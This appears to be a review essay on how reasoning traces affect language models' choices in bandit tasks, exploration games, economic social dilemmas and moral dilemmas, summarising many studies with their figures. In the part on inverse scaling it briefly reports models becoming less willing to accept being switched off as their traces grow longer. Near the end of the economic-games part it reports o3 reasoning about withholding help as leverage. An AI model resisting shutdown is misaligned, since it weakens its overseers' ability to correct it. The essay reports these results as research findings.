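In Zhang and colleagues' second task, the average payoffs of four options drifted over 300 rounds. People had the lowest regret. Thinking reduced the models' regret substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms. The thinking models still showed almost no directed exploration, so the traces probably helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the models keep better track of payoffs they had already seen. Most models also exploited heavily until around round 50, as if the payoffs were fixed, while people's behavior was steadier. Each setting had only 15 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

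Sudden changes in the odds are a harder test. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. One planet won 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, but at times these odds swapped or both planets won half the time. The odds changed once a model had picked the target planet, normally the better one, in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials if it had not. The changes followed either a fixed cycle or a random order.

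| Chooser | Order of changes | Switches after a loss | Trials spent on the old best planet after a reversal | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
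| People | Separate task | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a high total payoff can coexist with rigid behavior, but the payoffs weren't very high. The two planets' chances of winning always add up to one, so flipping a coin would win 125 of the 250 trials on average. The best model result is 11 wins above that, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did far worse than a coin in the fixed cycle. Rigidity lowers the payoff in this task because the chances change soon after a player settles on the better planet but can stay the same for 16 trials while it sticks to the worse one.

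The researchers also fitted a learning rule to the choices. After each outcome r (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), the value Q of the chosen planet changes by η · (r − Q), with separate learning rates η for wins and losses. Suppose a chooser values its current planet at 0.8 and the other at 0, and then loses. With the rates fitted to the fixed cycle, DeepSeek-V3.2's value falls only to 0.75, Gemini's to 0.33, and a person's to −0.56. The fitted β, which sets how strongly choices favor the higher-valued planet, gives the probability of picking the same planet again: about 93 percent for DeepSeek, 92 percent for Gemini and 32 percent for a person. DeepSeek usually stays because it hardly learns from losses, while Gemini learns from them but favors the higher-valued planet so strongly that it usually stays even when that planet's lead is small.

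This study didn't vary thinking. The models had to answer with a single letter, and the paper lists temperatures but no reasoning settings. The DeepSeek version it used is one that Ge and colleagues count as a standard model, while Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its minimum setting. Gemini's better results are consistent with a benefit from thinking, but they could equally come from other differences between the models.

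Language models can also learn badly by relying too much on the latest outcome. In Horowitz and Plonsky's *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash saw the payoffs of both options after every choice, so they had no need to explore. On average, they chose the option that had paid more in the previous round 78 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people. In one task, they could take nothing for certain or a gamble with a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 10. The gamble loses 0.1 on average, but the models chose it 74 to 90 percent of the time, and people 71 percent. The models did this even when each prompt listed all past payoffs. However, they had to answer with one character, and neither was a reasoning model.

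They also suspected that models would miss real patterns in the outcomes, such as alternation. *LatentGym* (2026) describes one such case, in which a Gemini model played ten bandit tasks in a row and the best button alternated between red and purple. The model kept favoring red and scored zero on four of the ten tasks. This was a single run, in which the model earned about half as much as GPT-4o.

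### Searching a large space of options

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, compared language models with people on the computer game Little Alchemy 2, where exploration matters more. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Of 259,560 possible combinations, only 3,452 work. In 500 trials, o1 found 177 elements on average, people found 42, GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama 3.1 models found 25 and 9. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human level.

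The researchers then tested two predictors of each choice: uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has rarely used, and empowerment, which is how many new elements a choice is likely to open up. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The standard models' choices depended mostly on uncertainty and almost not at all on empowerment, while o1's depended on empowerment more than people's did.

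R1's traces suggest that writing helps the model keep track of what it has already tried. On trial 200, R1 went through its inventory, checked possible pairs against earlier failures, and chose city and water because they might make a port. The combination failed, but R1 had not tried it before. R1 repeated old combinations less often than the standard models, which had to compare hundreds of past attempts without writing anything down.

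Pan and colleagues attribute the standard models' weakness to deciding too early within the forward pass. In the larger Llama model, information about uncertainty and the coming choice was most visible in the first two layers, while information about empowerment was most visible only in layer 72. However, an early signal that correlates with the choice doesn't necessarily mean the model has already decided. Removing the strongest empowerment signal made the model rely on empowerment even less, so this late information evidently affected the choice.

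The trace alone may not explain o1's lead. When GPT-4o was told to reason step by step and given hints about strategy, it found 43 elements, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. Solutions to the game are also available online, and o1 may have recalled more of them. In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025), only o1-mini and two standard models, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro, explored better than a random baseline.

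Knowing what words mean helps in Little Alchemy, but it can also reduce exploration. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with unlimited thinking usually tried three different options within three turns. When the options were items of clothing with real-world names, it had tried only about two after ten turns.

### Patterns that are hard to put into words

Deliberation makes people worse at some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six such tasks from psychology and tested whether chain-of-thought prompting also hurts language models. They reasoned that the structure of a task, together with traits that people and models share, could make both fail in similar ways. Performance fell on three of the six tasks: implicit statistical learning, visual recognition and classification with exceptions.

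Implicit statistical learning means picking up regularities without being able to state them. In a typical experiment, people see many strings of letters that obey hidden rules about which letters can follow which. They can then judge whether new strings obey the rules better than chance, though they can't say how. Writing out reasons probably hurts because the model looks for a feature that is easy to describe, such as "valid strings start with X", and applies it as a rule, ignoring many weaker regularities that a direct answer could have used all at once.

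The other two failures probably work in a similar way. A description such as "round face, brown hair" leaves out the details that distinguish similar faces. In classification with exceptions, most red objects might belong to group A and a few to group B. A learner who gets feedback could memorize the exceptions, but writing out a trace encourages the model to apply the general rule and repeat the same errors. On tasks where talking through a problem helps people, chain of thought helped the models or left them no worse.

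### When longer traces lower accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where accuracy falls as the reasoning trace gets longer. In their controlled setup, they requested different reasoning budgets. In their natural setup, they drew five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and compared the shorter traces with the longer ones.

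In the simplest task, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant details, such as a 61 percent probability that they are particular varieties. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent with longer reasoning traces, and to about 80 percent when the distractors were pieces of Python code. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the version with numbers. In the traces, the model first tries to use every detail in the prompt, then considers the simple answer, and finally returns to the distractors and gets the question wrong.

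Familiar wording can have the same effect. One question states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7 percent chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognized the birthday paradox and started a complicated calculation. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate here, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognize.

In a third task, which is closer to everyday judgment, models predicted 500 students' grades from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours are by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its errors grew, and its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, for which a model can easily write a plausible explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved and several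 other models showed no clear trend. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt largely removed the problem, because the models could look for similar students instead of relying on such explanations.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* objected that a model already confused in a particular run may both write more and make more mistakes. This objection also applies to Kraishan's token counts, and it is a serious problem for the natural setup. With five distractors, R1's accuracy in that setup fell from 70 percent for its shortest traces to 30 percent for its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget. The decline on logic puzzles was also more consistent in the natural setup. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting task declined in both setups, which is much stronger evidence that longer reasoning causes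 errors in that model.

The effect also isn't general. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant information, and they designed their own tasks to expose it. Kraishan likewise found that bias changed little with trace length. With longer traces, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent, while o3's share rose from 72 to 76 percent.

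No one appears to have published results for Liu's or Gema's tasks on the latest models, so it is unclear whether these failures persist. Related problems persisted into early 2026. *BrainBench* (2026), which tested common sense in models including Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intends. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where models replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning correlated with failure on questions about other people's beliefs. The objection about confused runs applies to that correlation too, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused some of them.

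## Cooperation and competition in economic games

In an economic game, a player's payoff depends on other players' choices as well as its own. The best choice for one player can be bad for the group, a conflict economists call a social dilemma. The first experiments on reasoning models in social dilemmas, in 2025, suggested that they cooperate less than standard models, but results from newer models are more complicated.

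### Two social dilemmas

In a public goods game, each of N players receives an endowment e and decides how much of it, c_i, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Player i's payoff is

π_i = (e − c_i) + α · Σ_j c_j / N

where α is greater than 1 but smaller than N. Each contributed point is therefore worth α points to the group, but only α/N, which is less than one point, to the player who gives it.

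Suppose four players have 100 points each, can contribute all or nothing, and the pot doubles. The table shows what one player earns.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player earns 50 more points by keeping the money than by contributing it, whatever the others do. But each player ends with 200 points if all four contribute, and only 100 if all four keep their money.

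The prisoner's dilemma creates the same conflict between two players. Suppose each has 100 points and can either defect by keeping them or cooperate by giving them to the other, who receives double. If both cooperate, each ends with 200 points (R), and if both defect, each ends with 100 (P). If only one cooperates, that player ends with nothing (S) and the other with 300 (T). In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

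Repetition can change this, because players can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose there is a probability δ of another round after each one, and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Continued cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ) on average, and defecting now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

which is 0.5 with these payoffs. Even a player who cares only about its own points can then have good reason to cooperate. This argument fails if both players know which round is the last. Defection is best in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Researchers therefore often hide the length of the game. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), which analyzes a model's traces sentence by sentence, the model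 plays thirty rounds but knows only that another round is likely.

### GPT-4o contributes less when it reasons

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first showed that reasoning can reduce cooperation. Li and Shirado gave GPT-4o the four-player round above 100 times per condition. It contributed in 96 percent of runs when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop occurred by five or six steps. In a separate test, GPT-4o had to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again, which cut contributions by 57.7 percent.

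The title comes from a 2012 study in which people who decided faster contributed more. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they reflect, but psychologists still dispute that interpretation.

One of GPT-4o's five-step reasoning traces suggests how the drop happens. The model clarified its objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and finally considered uncertainty and made sure its choice served its self-interest. That goal came from the model's reasoning, since the prompt gave only the rules and said that everything else, including the preferable strategy, was uncertain.

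Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and standard models from four companies. They added the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none.

| Model | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (standard) | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
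| Gemini 2.0 Flash (standard) | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all twelve comparisons, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model in which the researchers switched thinking on and off, and its cooperation in the two dilemmas fell by only four and six points. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without a reasoning trace. The large drops were between the two OpenAI models and between the two Google models, where differences in training may have contributed. But such differences can't explain the result from testing GPT-4o on its own, because its weights were the same with and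 without the reasoning steps.

Three other games tested whether a model would give up points to punish someone. In one, a participant takes points from another, and the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of runs and o1 in 59 percent. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its standard model, while the results for DeepSeek and Claude differed from game to game.

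In the last experiment, groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game. A group would earn 4,000 points more if everyone cooperated fully than if everyone kept their points. Groups of GPT-4o players gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 players gained 740. This assumes that the earnings Li and Shirado report are group totals, which seems likely from the numbers. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o started at 95 percent cooperation and o1 at 20 percent, and the group's cooperation settled below 50 percent. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in the same group, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

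### Public goods with rewards and punishments

Human groups often keep cooperation going by rewarding contributors and punishing free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models do the same. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

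An agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Payoff per round | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (standard) | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (standard) | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | 59% |
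| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | 98% |
| GPT-4o (standard) | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | 98% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | 28% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | 48% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | 70% |

All the standard models contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. Their groups stayed cooperative or became more so over time, while cooperation among o1-mini agents collapsed. The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini groups swung between cooperation and defection, but each played only one game, so their figures are uncertain.

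Average contributions by o3-mini rose with each level of reasoning effort, which doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. Payoffs still fell, apparently because of punishment. The medium-effort groups would have earned about 46.6 tokens per round from their contributions if nobody had punished, but they earned 41.5. Each token spent on punishment destroys four, whereas rewards only move tokens between agents. People in the original human experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while all the models did the opposite.

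Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the arguments in the agents' justifications. The increasingly cooperative groups appealed to cooperation 63 percentage points more often than the o1-mini groups. The o1-mini agents more often cited the benefits of free-riding or the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. One wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Every agent had to give a justification with its decision. These justifications are not o1-mini's internal traces, which OpenAI did not reveal.

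The cooperators' stated reasons were sometimes self-interested too. A Llama agent contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so contributing lowers the agent's own payoff unless it changes what others do. The agent's reasoning did include the possibility of changing others' behavior through rewards. Still, some of the cooperation among standard models may come from misreading the payoffs.

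### Newer models in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older standard models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The prompt presented it as an investment game. If both players cooperated, each earned 5 points, and if both defected, each earned 3. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other player earned 2.

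The researchers varied the partner's reputation, strategy and facial expression. The reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown. A partner with a generous strategy always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, whereas an extortionist partner cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while taking more of the points. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face, whose expression was neutral or fitted a cooperative or competitive person.

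The earlier pattern does not hold in this experiment. The reasoning models cooperated in 52 to 57 percent of rounds, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4o and 57 percent for Claude 3.5. With generous partners, the reasoning models cooperated in 91.2 percent of rounds, while the older models and a human comparison group together averaged 74.4 percent. With extortionists, the reasoning models cooperated in only 17.7 percent. They also cooperated more with partners described as cooperative (61.9 percent of rounds) than with those described as competitive (41.5 percent). The facial expressions had no overall effect on the reasoning models' choices but did change their predictions of what the partner would do.

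The reasoning models differed most in the last round, when partners can no longer punish a defection. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 usually cooperated with partners that had a good reputation and did so less often with those that had a bad one.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace, because the newer models also differ in training data, size and safety training, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. The reasoning models also had to explain every decision, while the older models explained theirs only in a separate set of runs.

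### Selfishness or calculation

Reasoning might reduce cooperation by making a model give less weight to other players' outcomes, or just by helping it work out that defection earns more points. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma can't distinguish these explanations, because defection maximizes a player's own points. A model will therefore look selfish if it treats the game as a problem about maximizing its points and solves it correctly.

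De Melo and colleagues also ran a harmony game, which looks like the prisoner's dilemma but has payoffs that make cooperation the better choice whichever move the partner makes. The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time and often copied their partner. The reasoning models cooperated in every round, whatever the partner did. If reasoning made models less cooperative in general, the reasoning models should have cooperated less than the older ones here too. They still cooperated in all but one round when thinking effort was set to its minimum, so much of this skill may come from training or general ability rather than a long reasoning trace.

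The dictator game is a better test of generosity because it needs no strategy and the player loses every point given away. Li and Shirado's reasoning models gave between 28 and 42 percent, so they were not purely selfish, but each gave less than its standard counterpart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 41 percent with thinking off and 32 percent with it on. This is probably the best evidence that a trace can make a model less generous, because better calculation of the payoffs can't easily explain the drop.

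In repeated play, defection can also harm the defector. The o1-mini groups earned slightly less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, while the GPT-4o groups earned 48. The o1-mini agents' shared approach was a poor way to earn tokens, but each agent didn't necessarily make a mistake, since one agent can't rescue a group of seven alone.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found the same problem in games of up to 500 rounds. Copies of one model played each other in four social dilemmas. They were told that another round was 99 percent likely and that they should maximize their long-term reward, so cooperation could be in each player's own interest. But cooperation fell in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game when the models were shown more past rounds. In a game about trust, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2 percent of the time when shown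 two past rounds and 9.5 percent when shown 80, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

Models often sustained cooperation better when they answered without a trace. In the most extreme case, the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 percent of the time without a trace and 6.9 percent with one. But in the other three games, it cooperated fully even with a trace. Liu and colleagues suggest that models often list past defections in their traces, which makes retaliation easier to justify. When the researchers replaced most of the history with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, keeping the prompt just as long, cooperation largely recovered.

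Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on traces that considered the long-term benefits of cooperation raised its contributions in the public goods game from 50 to nearly 100 percent with 80 visible rounds. Cooperation also rose in three games it had not trained on. This suggests that the content of a model's reasoning matters more than whether it reasons at all. The evidence is inconclusive because 98 percent of the training traces ended in cooperation, and the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the argument.

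### Instructions, opponents and model generations

Instructions can remove much of the difference between reasoning and standard models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told every model to maximize its own points. In one-shot dilemmas, the recent models nearly always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Under that instruction, a model that defects is doing what the user asked. The evidence that reasoning makes no difference here comes mainly from Gemini, because the prompt had the other standard models reason in writing before they chose.

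The same models became much more cooperative when the rules made cooperation profitable. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07 in one-shot games. The average rose to 0.59 when the same players were likely to meet again, and to 0.80 when players could agree on payments that depended on their actions. In the repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. Under these rules, the models most often cited their own payoff as the reason for their choices.

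When a game's wording is familiar, reasoning can make a model less likely to defect. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o never defected in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers reversed the payoffs, it defected in 70 percent of runs without a reasoning step but only 35 percent with one. In its reasoning, it identified the game as the prisoner's dilemma and applied the usual advice to start by cooperating, even though the payoffs had changed.

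A player's opponent matters as much as the rules. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, players averaged only 0.23 to 0.32 when they changed partners every round, even though they could see each new partner's record. Letting players talk can increase cooperation. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that reasoning models never cooperated in its social dilemma without help, but always did once they could exchange messages.

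Model generation and developer may matter more than either. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. Average cooperation in ten social dilemmas ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell across generations of OpenAI's small models, starting from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models. Three pairs of models in the study allow a closer look at the effect of reasoning.

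| Pair | Cooperation without thinking | Cooperation with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

These differences are tiny compared with those between models from different companies. In the same three pairs, thinking did improve play in games that reward planning several steps ahead. The comparison may understate the effect of reasoning, because even with thinking off, the models often wrote some visible text before choosing.

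A model can exploit the end of a game without extended reasoning. In Affonso's ten-round games, the prompt stated the number of rounds, and the standard model GPT-4.1 cooperated 47 percent of the time in the ninth round and 1.5 percent in the tenth.

Models capable of extended reasoning also differ from each other when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without any loss to themselves, and unconditional cooperation was better than any bargaining strategy. Even so, 39.3 percent of the private thoughts that o3 wrote before acting contained arguments for withholding help or using it as leverage. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the share was zero.

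## Moral verdicts and judgments about social groups

Moral dilemmas, unlike economic games, have no payoffs for comparing choices, and people who think hard about them still disagree. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would send it onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, so they favor saving the five in both cases. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome, and many of them accept pulling the lever but not pushing the person.

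The psychologist Joshua Greene has linked deliberation in people to more utilitarian judgments, so a reasoning trace might also make a model's verdicts more utilitarian.

### Thinking on and off in 100 scenarios

Madur wrote 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current disputes such as predictive policing and gene editing. Five models judged each one three times with thinking off and three times with it on. Each time, they gave a yes-or-no verdict and then named the ethical theory behind it from six options. The table compares the majority answers in the two settings.

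| Model | Verdict changed | Named theory changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Thinking rarely changed a verdict. Claude's reasoning was only 33 tokens long, about a sentence or two, so its stable verdicts are weak evidence of what long deliberation would do. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had the longest traces and changed the most verdicts, but Gemini changed fewer than GPT-5.5 despite writing six times as much.

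The named theory changed more often than the verdict in all five models. Some of these changes would probably have occurred even if thinking had no effect, because a model's three runs within a single setting disagreed about the theory on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Madur found no reliable shift towards any one theory in any model.

The order of the output may also matter. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that models appeal more to duties in traces written before a decision and more to consequences in explanations written afterwards. Madur's models gave their verdict before naming their theory, so the label may describe the explanation better than the deliberation.

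Across all the scenarios, the five models agreed with each other about as much with thinking as without it (0.79 and 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Thinking seemed to increase agreement on the 21 scenarios that had divided them, where the average number of model pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten.

The evidence for this improvement is weak. The p-value is 0.026, which isn't significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study. The selection of scenarios also favors an increase. Madur picked these 21 because the models disagreed about them with thinking off, and some of that disagreement would disappear by chance in any second round. A few changed verdicts would also be enough to produce the increase, because the average of 5.4 agreeing pairs means that most of the disputed scenarios had a single dissenter. When that dissenter switches,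 the number of agreeing pairs rises from six to all ten. Agreement fell on four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous, each of which gained a dissenter when thinking was on.

### Whether reasoning makes a model utilitarian

In 2025, Jürgen Pfeffer, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl asked whether smarter models become more utilitarian, and reported a much larger effect. In the lever version of the trolley problem, the reasoning model o1-mini endorsed pulling the lever in 99 percent of runs, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4o. In the footbridge version, the figures were 40 percent and zero.

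*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. The original prompt mentioned the dilemma only by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" One variant described the scene in full, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model endorsed sacrificing one person to save five, out of 100 runs per prompt.

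| Model | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (standard) | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini (standard) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

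In the lever case, the gap between reasoning and standard models depends on the prompt. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in only 14 percent of its responses to the original prompt, but 69 percent were refusals or gave no clear answer, so the low figure doesn't reflect a principle against pulling it. When the prompt described the scene or asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, GPT-4o endorsed it as consistently as the reasoning models did. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning makes answers about the lever more decisive and less sensitive to wording, but not more utilitarian.

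Reversing the question also supports the point about robustness. When the models were asked whether one should *not* pull the lever, so that "yes" meant leaving it alone, o3-mini still chose to pull it every time, and o3 did so in 89 percent of runs. GPT-4o mini answered "yes" in 91 percent of runs, the opposite of its usual verdict. Its perfect scores on the lever may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes", which makes it a poor counterexample to the idea that reasoning produces utilitarian verdicts, and GPT-4o is a better one.

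The footbridge results partly confirm the original finding. When the prompt described the scene, the two reasoning models endorsed pushing in 71 and 43 percent of runs, and the standard models never did. But o3 mostly called the push impermissible, while GPT-4o mini called it permissible. Under the original prompt, refusals hid much of the difference, with o3-mini declining to answer in 86 percent of runs. In the 2025 data, o1-mini mistook the footbridge scenario for a real crisis 28 times and recommended mental health services.

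Himmelreich compared separate models rather than one model with and without a reasoning trace, so differences in training could explain some of these results. GPT-4o's answers also changed over time, even with the same model and prompt. It endorsed pulling the lever in 30 percent of runs on March 5, 2026 and in 14 percent nine days later.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 27 trolley problems from a popular website. Thinking raised the share of "pull" answers by 7 percentage points, or about two scenarios, in both Qwen and Gemini. The change did not bring Qwen's answers closer to the votes of the site's visitors.

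A model that always pulls the lever in the trolley problem isn't necessarily utilitarian. Himmelreich notes that people who are willing to sacrifice one person may have selfish or antisocial attitudes rather than an equal concern for everyone. The lever case is also unusually famous, so a model's answer to it may not carry over to other dilemmas. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, found that nearly all models avoid causing direct harm by default and minimize total harm only when the prompt tells them to.

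### Appeals and examples in the prompt

Real prompts often contain hints about the answer the user wants. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested how such hints affect a choice between saving two groups of one to ten people. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers ran models from five families with and without reasoning, and for each choice they compared a neutral prompt with prompts that hinted in either direction. One hint was an emotional appeal ("It would make me really happy if you favored" one group). Another gave three examples in which someone had saved the smaller group.

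A hint moved the choice rate by 15 percentage points on average. Reasoning cut the effect of social hints (emotional appeals, stated user preferences and assigned roles) by an average of 65 percent, but more than tripled the effect of the examples. Results were similar on a benchmark about stereotypes that the researchers adapted. Reasoning reduced the effect of social hints by 5 to 26 percent there and again increased the effect of the examples by more than 200 percent. These changes in effect are measured in log-odds, which change quickly as a choice rate approaches 0 or 100 percent, so a tripled effect doesn't mean that three times as many choices changed.

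The difference may arise because, in the traces, models often rejected an appeal on principle but took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. DeepSeek, for instance, inferred from examples that the task gave priority to rich people. A company that uses past decisions as examples in a prompt could therefore pass on any bias in them, and a reasoning model might follow the pattern more closely than a standard one.

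### The word association test

In Madur's study, ten of the scenarios came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's nationality, race or religion. DeepSeek's verdict depended on that detail in three of the ten scenarios with thinking off and in one with thinking on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved from two to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. These improvements are encouraging, but each comes from only one or two scenarios. The measure also doesn't show which group received the harsher verdict.

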